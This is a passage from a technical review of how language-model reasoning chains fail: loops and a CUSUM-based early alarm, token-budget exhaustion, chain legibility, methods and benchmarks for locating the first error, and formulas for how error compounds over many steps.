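The loop may then sustain itself through attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when computing the next one. Duan and colleagues found that most of the weight went to the very first tokens and to the last 128 or so, which gives a V shape when plotted along the text. When the recent text consists of repeats, the model draws mostly on those, which makes another repeat more probable. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not alter the attention to see whether the loop would stop.

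Pipis and colleagues show that a very small share of the training data can have a similar effect. They made one in every 1,000 training walks a pure loop between the start and the hub. This barely changed how the model began a walk, but once it had looped several times, the probability that it would return to the start again rose towards 1.

### An alarm for approaching loops

If a chain starts circling before it repeats itself, a warning could come between the two. Duan and colleagues first trained a linear probe to distinguish looping text from normal text, which it did almost perfectly, but this only detects loops that have already started. To predict loops, they applied the probe to each sentence as the model wrote it and looked for a lasting rise in the probe's score.

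They did so with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a standard method for noticing that a noisy signal has shifted. It keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the probe's score for sentence t, and k is a reference value, which they set to the average score in normal chains. Scores above k raise the total and scores below k lower it, but never below 0. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h. With k = 0.5 and h = 0.8, five sentences might go as follows:

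| Sentence | Score x | x − k | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The alarm goes off at the fifth sentence. A single score of 0.9 among low ones would add only 0.4 to S, and that increase would then fade, so one odd sentence cannot trigger the alarm. As a further safeguard, Duan and colleagues required S to stay above h for several sentences in a row.

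The alarm was tested on statement loops in eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal chains for each. Depending on the model, it went off before the repetition began in 64% to 76% of the looping chains and gave false alarms in 24% to 34% of the normal ones. The early warnings came an average of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens, or 37 to 51 sentences, before the repetition. Without the extra safeguard, the alarm caught 72% to 86% of loops but gave false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal chains.

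These false-alarm rates are surprisingly high given how the researchers set h. For each model, they drew 50 normal chains for calibration and set h at or above the highest total among them. If the normal chains in the test had been similar, no more than about one in 51 should have triggered the alarm, so the calibration chains were probably not typical.

False alarms matter more where loops are rare. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell into statement loops on 6% of questions from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. If the alarm still caught 74% of loops and interrupted 24% of normal chains with this model, then in 1,000 chains it would catch 44 of the 60 loops but also interrupt 226 normal chains, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

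The test also provides little evidence about whether the alarm can predict which attempts at the same problem will loop. At temperature 0 a model writes essentially one chain per problem, so the looping and normal chains came from different problems. The alarm may have succeeded partly by detecting the kinds of problem on which the model tends to loop.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) also objects that neither this study nor related ones test alarms at a fixed false-alarm rate against a start of failure marked by annotators. Duan and colleagues used a rule to identify where verbatim repetition starts and measured lead time up to that point. The model may have been going in circles for some time before then, so 1,500 tokens of warning does not show that the reasoning was still sound when the alarm went off.

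Attention patterns may offer another signal. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) describes a monitor that uses them to sort chains into four states, including excessive reflection and persistent looping. It labels about 90% of chains correctly. The monitor detects excessive reflection from early in the chain, but its confidence that a loop is coming builds only gradually.

### Running out of budget

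A chain can run out of budget without looping, because the budget is too small. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested small models on choosing bids in auctions. The Qwen models often hit a limit of 1,024 tokens, but with a limit of 4,096, they and an 8B DeepSeek model ran out in at most 1.1% of decisions.

On harder problems, the gap in accuracy between chains that finish and chains that run out of tokens can be much larger. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, at temperature 0 with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the problems. It got 90.3% of those right, compared with 6.6% of the problems on which it ran out of tokens.

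In an earlier run with the same problems and settings, 56.5% of the chains finished. Of those, 96.5% were right, compared with 11.5% of the rest. At temperature 0 the two runs should have matched exactly. Tiny numerical differences probably changed a few tokens and therefore the text that followed. This suggests that for some problems the outcome is close to random.

Part of the gap in accuracy comes from the grading method, because a chain that never finishes gets credit only if the grading program happens to find the right number in the text. Some of the unfinished chains might have succeeded with more tokens. Oladri and colleagues say they saw no sign of this, but they allowed only a third of the 30,000 tokens that Pipis and colleagues did.

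They then tested whether hidden states can predict early on that a chain will not finish. After 50 tokens, a linear probe on layer 16 separated chains that would finish from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a classifier that used only entropy, repetition and token count. The probe did no better at later positions, scoring between 0.561 and 0.615 up to token 300. In a separate search of all 28 layers at token 150, layer 20 scored best, at 0.608. Averaged over nine positions, the probe beat the classifier by 0.035 (p = 0.063), which means that a lead this large would turn up about 6% of the time if the probe had no real advantage.

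Even these scores may be too high. The researchers subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so 0.45 became 0.55, which pushes the expected score of a useless probe above 0.5. With five test groups of about 40 chains each, such a probe would be expected to score about 0.53 if they made this change after averaging across groups and 0.58 if they made it before.

Difficulty was a better predictor than the probe. AIME problems run roughly from easy to hard, and in the earlier run the model finished only 18 of the 59 problems that were among the last five on their exams, compared with 95 of the other 141. Predictions based only on whether a problem was among the last five would have had an AUROC of about 0.66. The probe may have picked up some of the same information, and an experiment with one chain per problem cannot rule this out.

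The first token of a chain is one early sign that could differ between attempts at the same problem. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) links this token to the chain's length in three distilled models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Chains that open with "Okay" or "Alright" tend to run longer than those that open with "First" or "To".

### Estimating how much of the chain is left

A forecaster could also predict a chain's final length by estimating how far along it is. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict which tenth of a chain a token came from. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best probe for Qwen3-4B was right 35.9% of the time on chains of up to 16,000 tokens, but only 21.2% of the time on longer chains, the ones most likely to exceed a budget. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small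 mathematics model, accuracy fell from about 30% to 13%.

They also trained models to report their progress as a percentage while reasoning. The best version of Qwen3-4B was off by 16 percentage points on average in mathematics. If a model with a budget of 10,000 tokens reports 50% after 6,000 tokens, the implied total is 12,000, which is over budget. But if its true progress could be anywhere from 34% to 66%, the total could be from about 9,100 to 17,600 tokens, and the chain might still finish in time.

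Much of this skill comes from knowing how long chains usually are. On mathematics chains under 16,000 tokens, dividing the current position by the average length for that problem set gave an error of 18.8 points for Qwen3-4B, compared with 14.4 for the model's own reports. On a set of logic and spatial puzzles, simple rules like this often did better than the trained models.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each of 3,000 prefixes to check how much of the error was unavoidable, then compared how far along each continuation implied the prefix was. For Qwen3-4B, these figures differed from their average by only 2.7 points, so chance variation in length explains a small part of the error, at least on the somewhat easier problems in this test. Better estimates therefore seem possible, but they would not solve the problem of loops, because a chain that never ends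 has no true percentage to predict.

### Unreadable chains and mixed languages

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines a chain as legible if a person can read and follow its reasoning. Training can make chains less legible. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that when reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, nothing limits how far the language of the chain can drift from human language. Training on example chains does limit this drift.

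Sullivan and Koller compared reinforcement learning with training on examples in three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured legibility by having other small models guess each chain's answer from part of the chain, without the question. Reinforcement learning made chains from Llama and Gemma models harder to follow than training on examples did, even at similar accuracy. It made almost no difference for a Qwen model that could already solve many of the problems. They suggest that this drift arises when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning. They did not test whether the less legible chains were wrong more often.

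The best-known evidence of gibberish in DeepSeek-R1's chains depended on which company was hosting the model. A researcher who posts as Jozdien had R1 answer 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and had GPT-4o grade how illegible the chains were. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with a different hosting company. The share of chains scoring 7 or more for illegibility fell from 20% to zero, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%. The first company had probably set up the model badly.

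Illegibility was associated with failure in the original data, where 42 of the 60 chains that scored 7 or more ended in a wrong answer. But some of this association reflects the difficulty of the questions. On the questions whose chains averaged 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, and so were 48% of the answers from the second company, whose chains were readable. That company's overall error rate was 29%, so these questions were harder than most. The difference between 78% and 48% suggests that the faulty setup damaged both the text and the answers.

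Jozdien accepted the criticism in a reply to *r1 cot illegibility revisited* and described a further test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions. Legibility barely correlated with correctness overall, although on many individual questions the more legible chains did noticeably better or worse. This test is the most directly relevant to forecasting because it compares attempts at the same question, but the same hosting problem may have affected it.

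*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* compared 12 reasoning models and found that the reasoning chains of the best performers were the least useful to weaker models.

Switching between languages is a poor warning sign too. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that the amount of switching had no significant effect on accuracy, though bursts of switching were associated with worse results. Some switches help. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), using a probe to decide when a model should switch languages raised its accuracy in most settings. Sullivan and Koller recount that when DeepSeek's developers penalised language mixing in an early version of R1, the chains became easier to read but the model performed worse.

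## Locating the step where a chain went wrong

A warning is early only if it comes before the chain goes wrong, so anyone judging a forecaster needs to know when that happened. A program can find the start of a word-for-word loop by searching for repeated text, but to locate a reasoning error, researchers have to split the chain into steps, decide what counts as the start of the failure, label the steps and check the labels. Two studies from 2026 made these choices differently and reached nearly opposite conclusions about where chains go wrong.

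### Splitting the chain and defining the onset

Most researchers split chains into steps at blank lines, which models put between paragraphs. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each paragraph as a step. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) merges neighbouring paragraphs until every step has at least 400 tokens. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to group the paragraphs into sections, each covering one subtask, because a long chain has too many small steps for a person to label. Larger steps take less effort to label, but the labels locate an error less precisely. With 400-token steps, a label that is off by two steps can be off by 800 tokens.

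Onset can be defined as the first invalid step, which a reader can identify from the text alone, or as the unrecoverable step. The unrecoverable step also depends on the model, because a stronger model may recover from a prefix from which a weaker one cannot.

Studies differ on whether a step is wrong if it correctly uses a false value from an earlier step. Suppose step 4 contains a false value and steps 5 to 9 use it correctly. Zhu and colleagues counted a step as valid if it followed from the problem and the steps before it, so only step 4 would be wrong. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools, annotators marked every step that depended on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. Both rules put the first error at step 4, but the chain has one error under Zhu and colleagues' rule and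 six under the *AgentProcessBench* rule, so error counts from different studies are hard to compare.

### Four ways to label the steps

| Method | What it finds | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Invalid steps | Expert time | Annotators disagree about borderline steps |
| Judging model | Invalid steps | One long reading per chain | The judge marks a consequence of the error, or one false flag sets off many |
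| Exact checking | Steps that contradict a computed state | A new checker for each task | The software misreads the text before checking it |
| Rollouts | The unrecoverable step | Often more than 100 continuations per chain | Lucky or unlucky samples move the label |

Human labels are the usual standard, but they aren't perfect. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two people independently mark the first mistake in each run of an agent, with a third person to settle disagreements. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the mistake was.

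Annotators can also be swayed by labels they are shown. Fan and colleagues gave their annotators labels from three language models as a reference, and two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the model labels, they agreed with the original annotations on 84.1% of steps. The model labels may have biased the original annotators towards the same answers, but may also have helped them understand difficult steps.

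A judging model is cheaper, but one mistake can produce many wrong labels. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing errors in chains, gives an example in which a chain contained the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The automatic checker retrieved a related but different claim, treated it as a refutation, and flagged 18 steps in a row. Unlike a person who notices such a block of flags, a program that counts wrong steps cannot trace it back to one statement.

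Exact checking avoids this problem when a program can compute the true state, as in ARBOR's puzzles. However, a language model still has to translate the steps for the program and may misread them. Researchers can also insert an error themselves so they know where it is, but inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make.

Rollouts require a way to check final answers but no judge of the reasoning. Subhnil and colleagues sampled 8 rollouts at steps 0, 1 and 2 and at every second step after that, each up to 4,096 tokens long. A chain of 12,000 tokens and 30 steps would therefore need 17 prefixes and 136 rollouts. If every rollout reached the token limit, labelling the chain would take about 557,000 tokens, or 46 times its length. A search that gradually narrows the range of possible steps would use fewer tokens. When they simulated such a search on their stored results, it came within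 two steps of the full procedure's answer for 80.4% of chains and used 6.6 prefixes per chain.

The bigger problem is that rollout labels are noisy. Labels from a 4-billion-parameter model matched those from a more thorough run 63.8% of the time with 8 rollouts per prefix and 75.4% with 16. A rollout that reaches the right answer by an invalid argument also counts as a success.

### Early errors and late points of no return

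Zhu and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AMC and AIME competition problems. Gemini 3 Pro labeled each step valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. The researchers recorded an onset wherever an invalid step followed a valid one. More than 85% of onsets fell in the first 30% of the chain, and 43.5% of the wrong chains contained exactly one invalid step. After the onset, the model usually kept reasoning sensibly from its mistake, and wrong chains were much longer than right ones.

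Average token entropy per step rose sharply at the step where the chain went wrong, compared with the steps around it. Differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain this rise, because the steps belong to the same chain. Entropy was also higher in invalid steps than in valid ones overall, but that comparison mixes steps from different problems.

The researchers went back to the last valid step before each chain went wrong and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20% of the failed chains, at least one continuation reached the right answer. They used these findings to design GUARD, a method that tries short alternatives at uncertain points.

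Subhnil and colleagues instead looked for the point of no return. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually four times each, which produced 28,699 wrong chains from the smaller model and 24,871 from the larger one. Let Vₜ be the solve rate of rollouts from the prefix that ends at step t, where step 0 is the problem itself. A solve rate can fall and rise again, so they used the best solve rate still to come:

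V*ₜ = the largest of Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …, V_T

where T is the last step. The unrecoverable step is the first one at which V* is at or below a threshold of 0.1.

Suppose the solve rates for a wrong chain are as follows:

| Step | Solve rate V | Best still to come V* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

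Suppose the model misreads a condition at step 3, and the solve rate falls from 0.55 to 0.30. A judge may well mark step 3 as the error. But about a third of continuations from steps 3 and 4 still succeed, because the model sometimes rereads the question and corrects the mistake. If it then checks its answer against the misread condition at step 5 and declares it correct, it almost never recovers, so step 5 is the unrecoverable step.

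Both labels are correct. The reasoning became wrong at step 3, but this model could still have corrected it until step 5. The unrecoverable step doesn't have to contain an error, because a model can write a true statement that leads it away from the only approach it could have completed.

Even researchers who all use rollouts can locate the error at different steps, depending on the rule they apply. Earlier researchers picked the first step with the lowest estimated solve rate, which would be step 6 in this example. Subhnil and colleagues found that this rule and theirs chose the same step in only 15.4% of the relevant chains from the smaller model and 12.5% of those from the larger one.

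### Three types of wrong chain

Wrong chains also fall into three types according to V*, the best solve rate still to come. In a capability gap, V* is at or below 0.1 from step 0, so the rollouts rarely solve the problem from any point in the chain. In a near miss, V* stays above 0.1 to the end, so the model could still have reached the right answer from the last step checked. The third type, which Subhnil and colleagues call a PIT, starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable partway through, as in the example above.

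| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| PITs | about 39% | about 38% |
| Near misses | about 5% | about 9% |
| Median position of the unrecoverable step in PITs | 70% of the way through | 75% of the way through |

These shares barely changed when the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05.

The late medians cover only the PITs. More than half of all wrong chains are capability gaps, which under the same definition are unrecoverable at step 0, before the model has written anything. If we include them, the median for all wrong chains is step 0.

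Some of the apparent predictability may come from difficulty, because a capability gap mostly reflects the problem and the model, and a forecaster could in principle predict it from the problem alone. The model had a realistic chance of success and then lost it in only the other 44% to 47% of wrong chains.

The reported share of capability gaps may be too high, however. The original chains had a budget of about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout stopped at 4,096. If a problem usually takes 8,000 tokens to solve, nearly all the rollouts from its early steps will fail because they run out of tokens.

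Many PITs look more like a slow decline that finally crosses the threshold than like one disastrous step. Just before the unrecoverable step, the best solve rate still to come was usually already low, although in some chains it was above 0.25.

### What else separates the two studies

The results of Zhu and colleagues are more consistent with this account than they first appear. If new continuations from the last valid step led to right answers in a little over 20% of failed chains, then in most of the others every continuation failed, even though it started before the error. Many of those problems were probably too hard for the 1.5B model. A judge can find an early error in such a chain, but avoiding that error would not have produced a right answer.

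The studies' results also differ because they measure position differently. Zhu and colleagues divided the position where the error began by the length of the chain. Wrong chains run long because the model keeps going after its mistake, and the longer it continues, the earlier the error seems to occur by this measure. An error at step 20 is 50% of the way through a chain of 40 steps but 20% of the way through a chain of 100.

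Rollout noise, by contrast, tends to place the unrecoverable step too late. With 8 rollouts, a single success gives an estimated solve rate of 0.125, which is above the threshold, so the step is placed after that prefix. Suppose the true solve rate has fallen to 0.05 and there are five more prefixes to check. Each prefix has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one success in 8 rollouts, so there is an 87% chance that at least one of the five will make the label too late. Subhnil and colleagues rechecked some prefixes with 16 rollouts, where one success is not enough to exceed the threshold, but more than 80% of prefixes had only 8.

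The models, problems and step sizes differ too. A 1.5B distilled model may make more early mistakes than an 8B one, or be worse at noticing them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to apply both definitions to the same chains.

The position of the first error also depends on the task. Fan and colleagues found that in HotpotQA and GAIA, where agents look up information, many first errors occurred at the first step, often because the agent called a tool incorrectly. In τ²-Bench, where agents handle long customer-service conversations, first errors tended to come later, when the agent broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request.

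If errors cluster in one place, a program can locate them without reading the chain. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records from AI systems doing scientific work, 68.1% of first errors were at step 0, so always guessing step 0 would be right that often. This is partly because the software makes agents start with a tool call. Subhnil and colleagues used a similar rule that always picks the same relative position late in the chain. It came within two steps of the unrecoverable step for 47% of PITs from the 4B model, and no single hidden-state probe they tested did better.

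### How well models find the first error

The 2024 benchmark ProcessBench made finding the first error a standard test, but its solutions are short, and the first error is much harder to find in longer texts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that DeepSeek-V3.2 finds the first error in about 81% of the flawed solutions to ProcessBench's school-level word problems.

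He et al. built DeltaBench from 1,236 chains by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The chains averaged 4,418 tokens and 16 sections. People with master's degrees or doctorates labelled every section, and models then had to find all the wrong ones. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, found 57% of the wrong sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were wrong.

Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 40.8% across chains. The judges' scores were noticeably lower on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. Most models were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting bad strategies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models, so asking a model to check its own chains may be a poor way to label their errors.

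He et al. also used DeltaBench to test process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. The best one had an F1 score of only 29.2%, but its performance dropped less on long chains because it reads one section at a time. Its scores were more useful for ranking sections, and the section it scored lowest was wrong 49% of the time. All these models are now old, so their DeltaBench results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

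The newer benchmarks mostly use agents, which alternate between reasoning and actions such as running a program. Rahman and colleagues built Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 agent runs from software engineering, work in a computer terminal and bioinformatics. They asked six judges, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake. The table shows the best score by any judge in each column.

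| Type of run | Failed runs | Exact step found | Within three steps | F1 for detecting failure | F1 from calling every run a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 306 of 600 | 26.8% | 48.7% | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| Computer terminal | 541 of 721 | 32.3% | 54.2% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| Bioinformatics | 38 of 102 | 63.2% | 84.2% | 80.0% | 54.3% |

Bioinformatics runs average about 10 steps, compared with around 30 for the others. Within each type of run, the judges' guesses were also furthest from the faulty step on the longest runs.

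The last column makes Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it less convincing. On software and terminal runs, the best judge's F1 score was less than three points above the score from calling every run a failure. The judges also made different mistakes. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failures, but about two in five of its alarms were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of failures.

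Rahman and colleagues trained a 4B model, Scout, on about 1,900 labelled runs. It located first mistakes better than the much larger judges it was compared with, so size alone does not seem to be the obstacle. Scout also worked on bioinformatics runs, which were not in its training data. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after these tests and may do better than the six judges.

AgentProcessBench separately measures how well models judge individual steps and how well they find the first error. Its best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking turned on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but was right about the first error in only 65.8% of runs, including runs where it correctly found no error. On the longest quarter of runs, the judges' accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points on individual steps and by 10.8 to 21.7 points on the first error.

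Part of that gap arises because a judge has to label every step before the error correctly to find it, so a longer run of sound steps gives more chances for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, it will reach an error at step 11 without a false alarm 82% of the time, but an error at step 51 only 36% of the time.

A first mistake also doesn't always make a run fail. In Traverse's source data, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. They did so in 72% of runs in software engineering, where failing tests reveal errors, and 19% in terminal work, where feedback is poorer. A chain of thought without tools gets no feedback, so the model has to notice the mistake on its own. In about 43% of failed runs, annotators could not identify a single turning point, and the first-mistake scores exclude those runs.

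### Where an error shows and where it arose

Judges often flag the step where an error becomes obvious, which can be well after the step where it began. Suppose a model assumes at step 2 that a shop sold all its boxes, although the question doesn't say so. Steps 3 to 7 follow from this assumption, and at step 8 the model calculates that the shop has −4 boxes left. A judge that checks in order whether each step follows from the last may accept everything until step 8.

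A model judging a chain can mistake the step where an error shows up for the step where it began, and researchers try to prevent this with a warning in the prompt. The prompt in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tells a model that its answer was wrong and asks for the step where the error originated, "not just the symptom". It adds that a misreading or an unjustified assumption can look fine for several steps.

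In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models found their own first error more accurately when they had written their reasoning as separate, clearly marked thoughts. In ordinary chains, models with at least 14 billion parameters often pointed to a step after the first error. Restarting from just before that step would leave the first error in the prefix.

Wang, Yang and colleagues designed PRO, a method for tracing errors to their source. It checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the next step can reasonably follow from it. When the two checks disagree, it splits the passage into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five possible sources, rewrites each one and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. In the example, rewriting step 2 would help, but rewriting step 8 would leave the false assumption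 in place.

PRO's benefit depends on how far an error can spread. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on sums over triangles of numbers, where each result depends on earlier ones in a known way. On the smallest triangles, PRO scored 98.4% and a method that only checks forwards scored 99.4%. On the largest, which need the deepest reasoning, both were much less accurate, but PRO did better, scoring 56.5% against 46.6%.

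On ordinary word problems, PRO's advantage over forward checking ranged from nothing to about six percentage points, depending on the model. On medical reasoning the advantage was 8 to 15 points, but PRO also wrongly rejected more sound chains. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, PRO found the inserted error in 40.0% of flawed chains and accepted 71.1% of sound ones, while forward checking found the error in 27.6% and accepted 81.8%.

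These habits affect how we should read the early onsets that Zhu and colleagues found. The true errors came even earlier if Gemini 3 Pro tended to mark the symptoms of an error rather than the error itself, but later if it was too strict about tentative ideas at the start of a chain.

### Chains that begin with a flawed step

Early errors are common. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested in three ways how much damage these errors do. They defined the first step as everything a model writes before it first uses the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach.

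Researchers began with natural chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, sampling 64 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. They cut off each chain after the first step, made the model answer immediately, and compared this early answer with the full chain's final answer. They excluded problems that the model always or never solved.

With the 7B model, final accuracy was on average 40% lower when the early answer was wrong. The correlation between a correct early answer and a correct final answer was 0.60. Some of this correlation reflects problem difficulty, because early answers are more often right on easy problems. But the drop in accuracy remained large among problems of similar difficulty, at 43% for the hardest group and 33% for the easiest.

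An answer forced after the first step may be wrong because the model has not finished, even if that step contains no error. For example, a model that has correctly set up an equation but not solved it will probably guess. The result shows that a chain that has nearly reached the answer after one step is more likely to succeed, which is useful for forecasting but is weaker evidence about the effect of mistakes.

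Liao and colleagues dealt with this in their next experiment by planting an error. They took the written solution at the end of a successful chain, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new chain. They left this step correct in one version, and in the other they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

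| Model | Accuracy after a correct first step | Accuracy after an altered first step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

Both versions use the same problems, so the altered number must have caused the difference. But the test is unusually harsh, because a tidy, complete solution with one wrong number is more persuasive than the rough working at the start of a real chain, and a model might reasonably rely on it. The tests also don't show whether an error at the start does more harm than the same error later, because Liao and colleagues did not plant one in the middle.

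The last test uses LaBoR, a benchmark of 53 competition problems, each with a flawed first step written by the 7B model. These steps come from a pool of 667. A step qualified only if the 7B model could not immediately give the right answer from it and neither the 7B nor the 14B distilled model recovered when it continued reasoning. One qualifying step per problem was then chosen at random.

Even after this selection, most of the eight open models lost only 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with starting from the question alone, or about two to six problems out of 53. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved 47.2% of the problems either way. The models failed many of these problems even without a flawed start, so they had less accuracy to lose.

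A more accurate model does not necessarily recover better from a flawed start. Two models that other developers made by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved more problems than the original, but a flawed start lowered their accuracy by 9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the original. Outsiders cannot write the opening of a closed model's reasoning, so Liao and colleagues put the flawed step in the question for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model may then treat the step as someone else's work rather than its own.

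## How error builds up with the number of steps

The simplest forecast from length treats every step of a solution as a separate risk. Suppose each step has a probability e of going wrong and the model never repairs a mistake. A solution with n steps then succeeds with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1% and n is 100, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Here n is the number of steps the problem requires, not the length of the chain, which can vary widely between attempts at the same problem.

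Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how many steps a model can take before its success rate falls to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row without a mistake, and one that makes a mistake on 0.1% has the same chance of completing 693. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar reasoning to make a pessimistic argument on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

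### What repair does to the forecast

Reasoning models sometimes correct their own mistakes, and the effect on the forecast depends on when they can do so. If a model corrects 90% of its mistakes as soon as it makes them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. The curve then has the same shape but extends over ten times as many steps.

Alternatively, the model might be able to repair a mistake at any later point. If each step repairs a standing error with probability r, the chance that the work is right after n steps is

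r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero, so success levels off at r/(r + e). With e = 1% and r = 10%, that is 91%.

| Steps | No repair | 90% of errors repaired at once | 10% chance per step of repairing a standing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 91% |

The last column probably overstates success for a chain of thought, because an uncorrected error can become permanent once the model passes an unrecoverable step. Suppose that at each step an uncorrected error has a 9% chance of being repaired and a 1% chance of becoming permanent. The model then repairs nine errors in ten, but over many steps its success rate still declines roughly as in the middle column.

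Many errors also do no harm. If only about 11% of errors feed into the answer, as *ReasoningFlow* found for DeepSeek-R1, a model that errs on 1% of steps completes a 100-step solution without a harmful error about 90% of the time, even if it repairs none of its errors. The e in the formula is therefore the rate of harmful errors that the model fails to repair.

### An error rate that rises with depth

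The constant-error model also gives step 50 the same risk of error as step 5. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, challenge this for tasks that require a language model to track an exact state. In their main test, the language model must rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. A program applies the swaps to the starting list and checks the result. A puzzle's depth is the number of swaps in its shortest solution, which ranges from 1 to 60.

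Guo and colleagues suppose that the error rate at step i is e₀ + g·i, where e₀ is a baseline and g is the amount added at each step. The chance of getting m steps right in a row is the product of the chances for each step. Because 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), that product can't exceed exp(−the sum of the error rates). The step numbers from 1 to m add up to m(m + 1)/2, which gives the bound

P(all m steps right) ≤ exp(−m·e₀ − g·m(m + 1)/2)

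For GPT-4o, the fitted values amount to e₀ = 0.02 and g = 0.001. At 22 steps the exponent is −(0.44 + 0.253) = −0.693, so the bound is 50%. At 44 steps it is −(0.88 + 0.99) = −1.87, so the bound is about 15%. A constant error rate of 3.1% per step would also give 50% at 22 steps, but 25% at 44.

| Depth | Constant error | Rising error | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| 22 | 50% | 50% | about 50% |
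| 30 | 39% | 34% | 34% |
| 44 | 25% | 15% | |
| 60 | 15% | 5% | below 10% |

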